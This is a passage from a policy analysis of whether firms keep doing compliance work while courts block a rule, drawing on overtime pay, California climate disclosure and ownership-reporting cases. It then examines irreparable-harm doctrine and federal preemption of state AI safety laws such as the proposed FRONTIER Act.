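Some firms keep following a rule after a court has blocked it. In May 2016 the US Labor Department announced that it would raise the salary below which white-collar employees are guaranteed overtime pay from $455 a week to $913, starting on 1 December. On 22 November a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule nationwide at the request of 21 states and a coalition of business groups, according to Reuters' *A Federal Judge Just Blocked the Obama Administration’s Signature Overtime Rule* (2016). The rule would have extended overtime pay to more than 4 million workers.

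An employer could avoid paying overtime to someone just below the new threshold by raising that person's salary to $913. Quach (2025), in *Wage Hysteresis and Entitlement Effects*, looked for this in records from the payroll company ADP and found that employers raised salaries to exactly that level even though the rule never took effect. They did not claw the money back later. Over the next 18 months, the affected workers' pay grew no more slowly than that of colleagues who had already earned more than $913, and new employees did not start on lower pay. Firms with many affected workers had higher wage bills than firms with none, but total employment did not change. (An earlier draft had estimated that expansions of overtime coverage cost jobs, so the employment result is less secure than the one on pay.)

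Many companies said they went ahead because they had already made the changes or had made promises to staff that they intended to keep, according to the earlier draft, *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage* (Quach 2021). Walmart and Kroger had raised managers' salaries above the threshold and left them there. Survey responses collected by the Labor Department suggest that employers were worried about morale. An early legal note to employers on JD Supra suggested that those with many affected staff might want to delay raises, but told them to consider first what they had already promised.

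Similarly, Huet-Vaughn and Piqueras (2023) found in *The Asymmetric Effect of Wage Floors* that wages in a leading low-wage industry rose with a large minimum wage increase and were still higher five years after the increase was revoked.

The overtime case is fairly strong evidence because a raise is a recurring cost rather than a sunk one, and employers kept paying it when no law required them to. But the injunction came nine days before the deadline, when many employers had already promised raises. If the judge had ruled in June, far fewer would have done so.

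The comparison with AI companies is closest for staffing. If a company dismisses its evaluators after a favourable ruling, their colleagues will notice, but hardly anyone outside the team will know if it keeps them and runs half as many tests.

### California's climate-risk reports

SB 261, a California law, has more in common with AI safety statutes because it requires companies to assess a risk and publish the result. Companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change, with the first due by 1 January 2026. The Ninth Circuit blocked enforcement on 18 November 2025 while it considered an appeal. The regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), then opened a public docket for companies that wished to report anyway (CARB, *SB 261, Climate-Related Financial Risk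 Disclosure Program, Opening of Optional Public Docket*, 2025).

More than 130 companies had voluntarily reported under California's SB 261 by 19 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Early SB 261 compliance trends* (2026). By early May there were 154, according to OneStop ESG's *California SB 261 Climate Risk Reports* (2026), which estimates that the law covers roughly 10,000 companies. That is about 1.5% of covered companies, or about 3% if the law covers only half as many. Some others may have published reports without filing them, or finished drafts and kept them private. Cooley (2025) had suggested completing preliminary drafts in case the court lifted its order at short notice. Even so, most covered companies seem to have taken the opportunity not to publish.

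The companies that went ahead were mostly large, established and international. DLA Piper thinks many of them wanted to be ready to comply and to stay consistent with climate-reporting frameworks used elsewhere. About 88% based their reports on one international framework, TCFD, and some also cited European, British or New Zealand rules. OneStop ESG adds that investors, lenders and customers ask for this information regardless of the statute. Both explanations are plausible, but they are commentators' interpretations and aren't based on a survey of the companies.

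Reuse explains only part of the filing, since about 27% of the companies linked to a climate report they had already published and the rest wrote one specifically for SB 261. In a separate PwC analysis of nearly 100 early reports, 63% were the company's first climate-risk report. These companies had probably done most of the work before the injunction, which came only six weeks before the deadline. As with overtime, the case is evidence that some firms will finish work they have started, but much weaker evidence that they would start it.

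On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that SB 261 probably violates the First Amendment. The law remains blocked, so the companies that filed may never have had to. But the court let the state enforce parts of a companion law, SB 253, which requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those parts cover a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. The first reports were due the next day, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). No court had suspended that duty, but a company that had waited in the hope of a favourable ruling would have had one day to measure its emissions.

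### Cheap work, visible work and the rest

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that firms keep the parts of compliance that are cheap or easy to see, and drop the rest. The climate reports seem to support this objection. Of the 154 companies, 92% said that their boards oversaw climate issues, a statement that takes only a paragraph to write. Only 12% quantified the financial impact of the risks they had identified, and only 12% mentioned a formal plan for moving to a low-carbon economy.

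The raises also fit this pattern. Quach (2021) estimates that the largest gains went to the 5% of affected workers who would otherwise have earned within $180 a week of the new threshold, and so were the cheapest to lift above it. An AI company that behaved the same way after an injunction would leave its safety framework on its website and cut the expensive testing.

One reply is that many of these reports might have been just as thin without the injunction, because a company could meet SB 261's minimum requirements without producing what investors wanted. Firms also do shallow work under rules that no court has blocked. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, Deng and colleagues found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. This is a fair defence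 of the view that court rulings matter little, but it suggests that compliance work is often shallow whether or not a court intervenes.

A better reply is that companies did keep some of the expensive work. About 78% of early SB 261 filers disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions, which SB 261 does not expressly require and which take considerable effort to measure across a large company. OneStop ESG suggests that many of these companies were also preparing for SB 253 and built one set of data for both laws.

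If that is right, a second law with a deadline did more to sustain the expensive work than general good sense about safety. The EU duties on general-purpose models can now serve as that second law for an AI developer selling in Europe. But the matching European duties for a company that uses AI to screen job applicants are a year away, and an injunction in Colorado would leave it with only pressure from customers and insurers and the fear of being sued as reasons to continue the work.

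## The view that early lawsuits prevent wasted spending

If the employer then drops the work, the companies and trade groups that challenge technology laws in court would not necessarily count that as a loss. They argue that a firm should not have to pay to meet a duty the state had no power to impose, and that firms waste less money when courts rule sooner. The earlier compliance example supports the point about timing, since knowing the outcome in advance saved each firm $3 million on average.

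Small businesses made this argument in December 2024 against the federal beneficial-ownership rule, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response in Opposition to Defendants-Appellants' Emergency Motion for Stay Pending Appeal*, their lawyers, Kruckenberg, Clase and Grossman (2024), cited the Treasury's own estimate that compliance would cost $22.7 billion and take 126 million hours in the first year. They also argued that a company that filed under protest would have disclosed what it wanted to keep private, and that its claims might then become moot. An injunction would keep things as they were until the judge had decided.

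The argument works best for an early final ruling, but early lawsuits usually produce preliminary injunctions. A higher court can undo these, as one did with the injunction against the Texas app-store law. Some early lawsuits do not produce even an injunction. The trade group NetChoice sued over Tennessee's law on children's social media accounts in October 2024, three months before the law took effect. In August 2026, a Sixth Circuit panel sent the case back to the trial court, which had not yet considered whether the law was likely to be unconstitutional (*NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti*, Batchelder, 2026, writing for two of the three judges).

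### *Thunder Basin* and the courts that followed it

The cost of complying with a rule can be irreparable harm. Damages can normally compensate for a financial loss, but federal agencies and states generally have sovereign immunity, which protects them from claims for damages. A firm that spends $10 million complying with a rule that a court later strikes down will usually get none of it back.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) that a company obeying a rule that courts later strike down "almost always" suffers irreparable harm, because it cannot get back what it spent. The Supreme Court held in that case that a coal company had to take its objection to a mine-safety requirement through a specialist commission and could not go straight to a trial court. Scalia agreed with the result but made his argument in a separate concurrence, which does not bind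 other courts. Some appeals courts have since adopted his view as their rule.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, is one of them. In *Restaurant Law Center v. United States Department of Labor*, Duncan (2023) wrote that unrecoverable compliance costs typically count as irreparable harm if they are more than trivial. Restaurant groups had challenged a rule limiting how long tipped staff could spend on other work while earning the lower tipped wage. Their witnesses expected managers to spend at least eight or ten extra hours a week on monitoring, while the Labor Department assumed ten minutes. The judges did not ask the groups to state these costs in dollars.

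The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, also counts these costs even if they are common and small, but their size affects how much they weigh against other interests. Batchelder acknowledged that the Second, Third and Seventh Circuits had ruled the other way. Those courts reasoned that new regulation commonly imposes compliance costs, so a firm needs to show something more. Otherwise, challengers of almost any new rule could meet this part of the test.

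The disagreement matters for AI because New York is in the Second Circuit and Illinois is in the Seventh. A developer challenging either state's frontier law in federal court probably could not cite ordinary compliance costs as irreparable harm, although it could against a similar law in Texas or Tennessee. In New York, it might instead argue that having to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech. Courts treat even a brief loss of that freedom as irreparable harm, but the developer would first have to persuade the judge that the law probably violates it.

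States also answer that a company can sue the officials personally. Officials have qualified immunity unless they violate clearly established law. Tennessee's attorney general therefore argued that if NetChoice's case was strong enough for an injunction, its members could recover their money from the officials and would not need the injunction. Batchelder rejected this because a company can have a winning case even if the law was not clear enough that the officials should have known they were violating it.

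### The ownership rule in the Texas court

Amos Mazzant, a trial judge in Texas, blocked the ownership rule on 3 December 2024, four weeks before most companies had to file. He found that the plaintiffs would "suffer unrecoverable compliance costs absent emergency relief," and that the rule also threatened their constitutional rights. The government had earlier called their request premature because no injury could be imminent for more than six months, but that argument no longer applied by December.

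When the government asked Mazzant to suspend his own order, it gave much more detail about the harm from blocking the rule. The Treasury had spent $4.3 million on publicity. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, was also about to review the United States, which it had already rated non-compliant on ownership reporting. A worse result could put the country on a public list of those with serious failings and make it harder to press others to reform. In *Texas Top Cop Shop, Inc. v. Garland* (2024), decided in the Eastern District of Texas, Mazzant accepted that these efforts appeared significant and noted that the plaintiffs had not disputed the evidence. He still refused because he thought the statute's "grave constitutional flaws" mattered more, so his view of who would win largely decided how he weighed the harms.

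Six days later, a Fifth Circuit panel disagreed with him on both points in *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Garland* (2024). It thought the statute was probably valid and called the harm to the businesses minimal. A simple company would need about ninety minutes to file, or $85 worth of time, and none of the plaintiffs had claimed to have a more complicated structure. The $22.7 billion in the challengers' brief came from the same Treasury analysis and works out at roughly $600 or more per company, so using a simple company as the example favoured the government. The panel did not dispute that the businesses could not recover the money, but it thought the sum was small beside the public's interest in fighting financial crime.

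An AI developer facing millions of dollars in testing costs would have a larger burden for a court to weigh. But it would need to document those costs, and the panel said the ownership plaintiffs had not documented theirs "with any particularity."

### Does the test reward holding back?

An injunction can prevent only costs that a firm has not yet paid. If a compliance programme costs $8 million to set up and $2 million a year to run, a firm that sues before starting can cite $10 million of unrecoverable spending in the first year, while one that has already built the programme can cite only $2 million. A firm that intends to sue therefore has a reason to sue before the deadline and not to spend the money until then.

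The restaurant case suggests that this reason applies in practice. The trial judge had refused an injunction partly because compliance costs "should have already been incurred" by then. Duncan and one colleague reversed the decision, but they relied on the continuing cost of monitoring staff. The dissenting judge thought the restaurants had probably already paid the one-off costs of learning the rule and adjusting schedules.

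A cheap alternative can also weaken the claim. Two NetChoice members, Nextdoor and Dreamwidth, chose to bar minors from opening accounts in Tennessee instead of building parental consent systems. The dissenting judge in that case thought this seemed to contradict their claim that compliance would be expensive.

Work done to comply with another law may also weaken a company's claim that a new law would force it to spend more. Tennessee argued that the same two companies should already have paid for compliance under a federal children's privacy rule. The majority disagreed because the federal rule was much less demanding and did not require them to verify every user's age. A developer that had built one testing programme for Europe and California would find it harder to argue that a third state's law was more demanding if that state required the same tests.

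Suing very early does not solve the problem, because a firm seeking a stay must also face compliance costs soon. In the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), Justice Kavanaugh thought that challengers to a power-plant rule had a strong case on at least some points. But he agreed to deny a stay because they did not have to start compliance work until June 2025 and a lower court would probably rule before they suffered irreparable harm. The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *Bonus 103*, called this view of irreparable harm "exactly right." The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, partly credited the agency for setting deadlines that left time for judicial review and the lower court for agreeing to hear the case quickly. Under such a timetable, a firm can get a ruling before it has to spend much, and it gains little by deliberately delaying.

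Other features of the case law also weaken the incentive. The Fifth Circuit accepts running costs as sufficient, and many AI safety duties recur because a developer has to test each new model. The firm with $2 million a year left to spend would easily meet that standard. In a suit by a trade group, most members can comply on time without damaging the case, since Batchelder required evidence of costs from only two. However, she told the trial judge to consider whether an injunction based on costs should protect only the members that had alleged them. If the injunction is limited in that way, each member that wants protection will need costs of its own that it hasn't yet paid, and so will have more reason to hold back.

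But a firm that waits to prepare may be caught out. Two days after the Texas injunction, Hinshaw's *Texas Judge Issues Preliminary Nationwide Injunction Against Corporate Transparency Act* (2024) advised companies to prepare their filings anyway, citing penalties of $591 a day and up to two years in prison. Hinshaw was right to worry. The appeals panel showed little sympathy for companies that had delayed, observing that Congress had passed the law almost four years earlier and that the injunction had lasted less than three weeks.

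None of these rulings shows that a company delayed spending to improve its lawsuit. A firm with no programme may simply have been waiting for the legal question to settle, and its lawyers may then have used the lack of a programme in their case. The incentive to delay probably matters most to a firm that has already decided to sue and faces a large one-off cost. By itself, it is unlikely to change the budget of a firm that is outside the lawsuit or whose costs mostly recur.

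### Blocking a valid rule and enforcing an invalid one

A judge who has to decide before trial may allow enforcement of a rule that turns out to be invalid. Firms then pay for work the law never required, and may pass part of the cost on to customers. They may also have to publish information they had a right to keep private. If the judge instead blocks a rule that turns out to be valid, this harms the people it would have protected, who are rarely parties to the case. It also puts firms that complied on time at a disadvantage against competitors that did not.

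Mondaq's *irreparable harm to the irreparable harm standard* argues that courts should ask only whether a firm's loss is unrecoverable, regardless of its size. But the public's loss can be unrecoverable too. Someone injured while a valid safety rule is blocked might be able to sue the company responsible, but damages cannot undo a death, and few companies could pay the damages from a catastrophe.

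A simple calculation shows how the balance can shift. Let q be the chance that the rule is invalid, C the compliance cost that firms cannot recover, and H the average harm that the rule would prevent while the case continues. Blocking the rule is the cheaper mistake to risk if

qC > (1 − q)H.

In a hypothetical case, q is 60%, and the industry spends $50 million a year on compliance that has no use apart from meeting the rule. Enforcing the rule for a year therefore wastes $30 million on average. The rule guards against an accident that would cost $100 billion.

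| Cut in the yearly chance of the accident | Harm prevented in a year, on average (H) | Average cost of blocking the rule | Average cost of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $4 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $400 million | $30 million |

The answer changes when the rule cuts the yearly risk by about 1 in 1,300, even though the judge thinks the challengers will probably win. The calculation excludes accidents that an invalid rule might prevent, because the state had no right to demand that protection. Nobody can currently estimate this risk precisely enough to say which row a real AI law belongs in. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, a judge who blocked the law for a year would almost certainly see no resulting harm.

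Courts do not handle the risk of rare catastrophes well. In July 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld an injunction against a federal order aimed at money-services businesses in certain border ZIP codes (Ninth Circuit, 2026). It gave more weight to the concrete threat to one small firm's survival than to the government's "speculative" claims about public safety. A rare catastrophe will nearly always look speculative next to a firm's accounts. The Fifth Circuit presumes that a government suffers irreparable harm whenever a court blocks its statute, which favors the government, but the presumption is the same for a law on paperwork as for a law on biological weapons.

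Severity should not decide every case in the state's favour, since a state can describe almost any rule as a precaution against disaster. H depends on how much the blocked duty would have reduced the risk during those months. A duty to publish a document may have reduced it only slightly. A duty to test for catastrophic risk could have reduced it more, because customers give developers little reason to run such tests.

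A government's own delays can also undermine its claim that the matter is urgent. Kruckenberg and colleagues pointed out that the Treasury had set the reporting deadline more than three years after the earliest possible date, giving up the same benefits whose loss it later called irreparable. The Fifth Circuit panel was not persuaded, but other judges might be. Colorado had already postponed its AI law by several months, so it would have had some difficulty convincing a court that an injunction of the same length was dangerous.

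## The dispute over one federal standard for AI

A lawsuit over an AI law usually decides only whether one state's statute survives, whichever side wins. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, made this point in a June 2026 article for the Washington Legal Foundation and concluded that broad preemption has to come from Congress. Much of the technology industry wants Congress to replace the state laws with a single national standard. Supporters say that dozens of state laws raise the cost of compliance and make it harder to predict what compliance will involve next year. Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has enacted no substitute, and that the campaign to override the states itself gives firms reason to doubt that today's duties will last.

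### The case for a single rulebook

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 laws. The count comes from CCIA, the trade group that challenged the Texas app-store law. Each law has its own definitions and forms, and a court or legislature may change any of them. Suppose ten states each have an AI law with a one in ten chance of changing each year. If the changes are unrelated, there is about a 65% chance that at least one law changes in a given year, so a firm operating in all ten states would have to revise something in most years. A single federal law with the same chance of changing would require revisions about once a decade.

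Much of the compliance spending that rises with the number of statutes is also the spending firms have most reason to postpone. Ten statutes need ten legal analyses, and an analysis is worth almost nothing once its statute is struck down or preempted. A start-up may pay a lawyer as much as a large company does to read the same statute, and Baker Botts notes that the White House has presented a national standard as especially helpful to start-ups.

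CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is weak evidence of what firms spend on compliance. It also depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

A better argument for a federal standard comes from Bullock (2026), a critic of broad preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock argues that state governments lack the capacity to run a technically demanding audit system for out-of-state companies. Illinois's frontier law requires independent audits but gives no agency express power to write rules for them. Developers pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke licences. Bullock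 also points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, which the state has no realistic way to improve. Detailed federal rules would give firms a better idea of what an adequate programme looks like before they pay for one.

The patchwork of state laws is still small for frontier developers. The frontier laws at issue are those of California, New York and Illinois, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the leading House bill because it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork," according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. State laws on how businesses use AI, for example in hiring, vary much more, but the bill would leave most of them in place, so an employer with staff in twenty states would get little relief from it.

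### Seventeen months of federal attempts

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create the AI Litigation Task Force. It also sought to deny states with "onerous" AI laws part of their money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. By 11 March 2026, the Commerce Department was to publish an evaluation of onerous state laws and a notice setting out the funding condition. By the same date, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when that power preempts state AI laws. Within 90 days of Commerce's evaluation, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models.

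Only the Justice Department met its deadline. On 22 June, more than three months after Commerce's deadline, Jung reported that the department had published neither document, so the FCC's 90-day period had not begun. The FTC also missed its deadline. By mid-June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The task force had meanwhile joined xAI's suit against Colorado, which rewrote its law before any court ruled.

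In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. Its main compromise would bar states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years in return for federal duties on frontier developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reporting and the use of independent verification organisations among those duties.

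On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its overdue policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the draft treats federal regulation as implicitly overriding a law like Colorado's original AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that law in May.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it set no time limit on this ban. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September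 on a different draft, which would give AI firms a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act's ban to floor preemption, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

These measures differ greatly in what they can do to a state law.

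| Measure | Legal effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Would have barred enforcement of most AI-specific state laws | Defeated |
| Executive Order 14365 | None directly; it directs federal agencies | Task force active since January; Commerce's evaluation and funding notice were overdue in June |
| White House framework | None; it asks Congress to legislate | No statute has followed |
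| FTC policy statement | None by itself; it gives the agency's reading of federal law | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act | None unless enacted | Replaced by a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act | None unless enacted | Not enacted, and Trahan wants to rewrite its preemption clause |
| Senate draft | None unless enacted | Not enacted |

A president can tell federal officials which lawsuits to bring, but cannot repeal a state statute. The White House can attach a condition to a federal grant only if the law that created the grant programme authorises it. Even a lawful condition only gives a state a reason to change its AI law, and firms must comply with that law until the state changes it.

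The FTC's position is similar. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law through binding regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them, and a policy statement is not a binding regulation. The FTC could argue in court that a particular state law conflicts with federal law, and a judge would decide. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law at all. That claim may be too broad, but a firm that stopped complying with a state law because of the policy statement would have little protection if a court disagreed with the FTC.

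Unless both chambers act within weeks, no bill will pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The FRONTIER Act would then lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

### The doubt that the campaign creates

Defenders of state law can therefore argue that the federal campaign has produced a great deal of uncertainty and no replacement for state law. A frontier developer in California has a statute in force. Without federal attempts to override it, the developer could treat it much like any other state law and build a lasting compliance programme. Instead, the developer has had to track an executive order, a framework, an agency statement and several bills, which differ on how much state law to override and for how long.

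Commerce's missed deadline made this worse because firms had to guess whether their state's law would be on its list of onerous laws. A published list would have alarmed firms covered by the listed laws but reassured others. The White House said it would not target laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That offers some guidance, though it is arguable whether a hiring law would qualify.

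The order has not stopped the states either. Legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the previous year, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by ABC News. Illinois passed its frontier bill almost unanimously. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment," but he signed it.

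Defenders also value the states' ability to respond to new risks. Bullock thinks broad preemption would do the most damage by blocking laws that states have not yet written, because Congress has a much harder time passing AI legislation than states do and might leave a 2026 framework in place for years. Some in the industry share part of this concern. Jung reports that Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, has argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority."

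The states also cause some of the doubt. A legislature that can respond quickly to a new risk can also respond quickly to lobbying. Colorado's legislature postponed its own law in 2025, before the executive order, and a firm that had prepared early would have had good reason to feel punished for doing so.

Still, the two sides are mostly describing different problems. Having many state laws makes compliance more expensive, especially legal analysis and paperwork. It does not make a firm's core testing less likely to be useful, and may make it more so, since the same tests can serve several laws. The threat that federal law will override state laws makes every part of a compliance programme less likely to be needed. A firm should therefore worry more about an override when deciding whether to build expensive test systems, and more about the number of laws when deciding whether to hire another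 compliance lawyer.

### Ceilings, floors and temporary bars

How much the threat of preemption matters depends on what firms expect Congress to pass. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build an audit programme for a state law. It thinks the law has a 90% chance of surviving in court and that Congress has a 40% chance of soon passing some kind of preemption.

| If Congress acts, it passes | Chance that a law will keep requiring the audits |
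|---|---|
| A ceiling with no federal audit duty | 54% |
| A ceiling with a similar federal duty, also 90% likely to survive | 90% |
| A floor, and the state duty is strict enough to stand | 90% |
| A three-year bar with no federal audit duty | 54%, with a possible return after three years |

The 54% is the 60% chance that Congress does nothing, multiplied by the 90% chance that the state law survives. In the earlier compliance example, a firm whose work had no residual value needed a 62.5% chance before it would build. By that threshold, this developer would wait if it feared a bare ceiling or a temporary bar, and build if it expected a floor or a ceiling with a matching federal duty, even though its forecast of whether Congress will act is the same in all four cases.

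A ceiling makes planning easier for a firm because no state can demand more than the federal standard. The firm can decide how large a programme it needs and stop there. A floor lets duties rise, so a developer might meet today's strictest state law and find that another state requires more next year. CCIA's members could reasonably complain that this leaves them with much of the patchwork they have now. But a firm has little reason to delay work that is already required just because a state might later require more. Bernanke's rule that only potential bad news justifies waiting supports this, because the bad news here would be the disappearance of the duty, and a floor makes that less likely.

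The three-year bar was meant to keep Congress engaged, and Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the bar's expiry would force Congress to revisit the issue. But the bar would also leave firms guessing about their state duties, which would disappear and then return after three years unless Congress extended the bar or the states repealed their laws in the meantime. The federal duties in the June draft would have softened the effect on frontier developers, who would still have needed audits. Other firms covered by the bar would have had no such federal substitute.

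### A firm with an Illinois audit programme

Suppose a frontier developer has built an audit programme to comply with Illinois's law. The programme costs $4 million a year to run. If the developer disbands it, starting again will cost an extra $6 million to hire new staff and auditors and reconstruct what it can of the missing records. Then, on 1 July 2027, the president signs the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026.

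The developer first has to work out whether Illinois can still enforce its audit duty. The preemption clause in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new." Illinois's duty remains enforceable if "new" means adopted after the federal Act, but may be preempted if it means going beyond the Act's own obligations. The sponsors evidently intended the second meaning, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. A court could still give the statute's wording more weight than the summary.

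If the federal bill overrides the Illinois audit duty, that duty would end at once, but the federal one would not start until a year after enactment. From July 2027 to July 2028, our developer might therefore have no legal duty to commission an audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has criticised this kind of mismatch because the bill would displace state laws immediately, while the federal market for checking developers' safety work would take years to set up.

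Keeping the programme going through that year would cost $4 million. If the developer disbanded it and the federal duty took effect on time, rebuilding it would cost $6 million. Leaving aside what the audits are worth to customers or European regulators, the developer should keep the programme if it thinks the duty is at least 67% likely to take effect on time. If the gap lasted longer than eighteen months, keeping the programme would cost more than rebuilding it, so disbanding it would save money even if the developer were certain to need it again.

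A developer has some reason to doubt the Act's timetable. The Commerce Department missed its deadlines under the executive order, and the Act would give it 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that auditors would check. If Commerce were late, the audit deadline would not move, so the developer might have to hire an auditor without knowing exactly what its framework had to contain.

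The federal audit duty also depends on a developer's size. It covers developers that, with their affiliates, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer subject to Illinois's law would lose its audit duty for as long as its spending stayed below that threshold. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by Commerce. Its existing auditor might not qualify for a licence.

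Floor preemption might not close the gap. Under Trahan's November outline, a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. Illinois's audit requirement and the federal one have very similar wording, so a court might find them equally protective and rule that Illinois's is preempted. Illinois could argue that an audit required now is more protective than one required next year. Congress could avoid this dispute by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

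### Would a federal statute end the doubt?

A single federal standard would probably settle some questions quickly. Firms would no longer have to wonder whether the executive order's evaluation of state laws mattered, and a clear federal ceiling would make some state laws plainly unenforceable. But the arguments over the June draft show that the scope of preemption could remain in dispute. Trahan's office said in its FAQ that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt two other California laws, one of them only in part. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt several state laws, including the three frontier laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly also preempt a Texas AI law, Colorado's replacement law and some California privacy regulations, and might preempt state laws on chatbots used by children.

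Much of this disagreement was about the words "specifically regulating." Bullock could find no earlier preemption statute that used them, so courts would have had no firm precedent. The phrase is narrower than "relating to," which appears in other preemption laws and covers almost any connection with the subject. But courts might still consider a state law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of certain meat, while federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Court held that federal law preempted the ban because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." Similarly, a court might treat a state law for companies that offer chatbots as a rule on model development if they could comply only by retraining the underlying model.

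The FRONTIER Act is more precise, but its savings clauses, the provisions that list which state powers survive, would also need interpretation. They protect generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules on how businesses and consumers use AI, laws on harm to minors, and laws on states' own use of AI. A state might, for example, require the maker of an AI diagnostic tool to report serious failures to its health department. The bill defines a developer as anyone who builds or trains an AI model, not only frontier companies, and its definition of incident reporting includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model." Read literally, the bill could displace the health rule, and the toolmaker might have no federal duty in its place. The sponsors' summary refers only to catastrophic risk, which suggests that they did not intend this. ARI has raised a similar worry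 about laws that protect patients and consumers.

Under a federal floor, courts would instead have to decide how to judge whether a state law is more protective than the federal standard. If a state required stricter audits but allowed slower incident reporting, a court could compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty. Its choice would determine whether a firm had to keep its faster reporting system for another state, its more demanding audits for this one, or both.

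A federal standard could also face lawsuits. Developers could make the same free-speech argument against a federal duty to publish a safety framework as against a state one. On the day the White House released its framework, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." If one federal law replaced several state laws, a single successful challenge could also end the requirement. In the earlier example, three unrelated state laws, each with a 50% chance of surviving, gave a firm an 87.5% chance of needing its tests. A single federal law would have to be that likely to survive and be enforced to give the firm as much reason to build them.

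The government could stop enforcing the statute even if it survived, just as the Treasury stopped applying the federal ownership-reporting law to American companies in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would also let Commerce raise, but not lower, the spending and computing thresholds. Higher thresholds could release some developers from their duties, though they would get at least 180 days' notice.

To guard against weak federal enforcement, the bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive audit reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The June draft had a similar arrangement, which Trahan's office said would stop the federal government from being "a single point of failure." This should make developers more confident that the duty will be enforced. But Commerce would write the opt-in procedures, and a state could not start a case against a developer while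 the Justice Department was already suing over the same violations.

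## Do firms hold back while a rule is in court? Evidence from power plants

Economists can rarely measure how legal doubt affects compliance spending. Nobody records how doubtful a rule is, and a lawsuit usually puts a rule in doubt for a whole industry, leaving no unaffected firms for comparison. American power plants are an exception. Federal monitors record what each coal-burning unit emits, public data show which units have pollution controls, and in two cases some plants faced much more legal doubt than similar plants did.

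### Three states that tried to leave an air-pollution programme

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule in May 2005 to reduce sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants in 28 eastern states. Plants already needed one permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and from January 2010 those under the new rule would need two. Permits saved from earlier years would keep their full value, so plants could profit by cutting emissions before 2010. Permit prices rose as soon as the EPA announced the rule.

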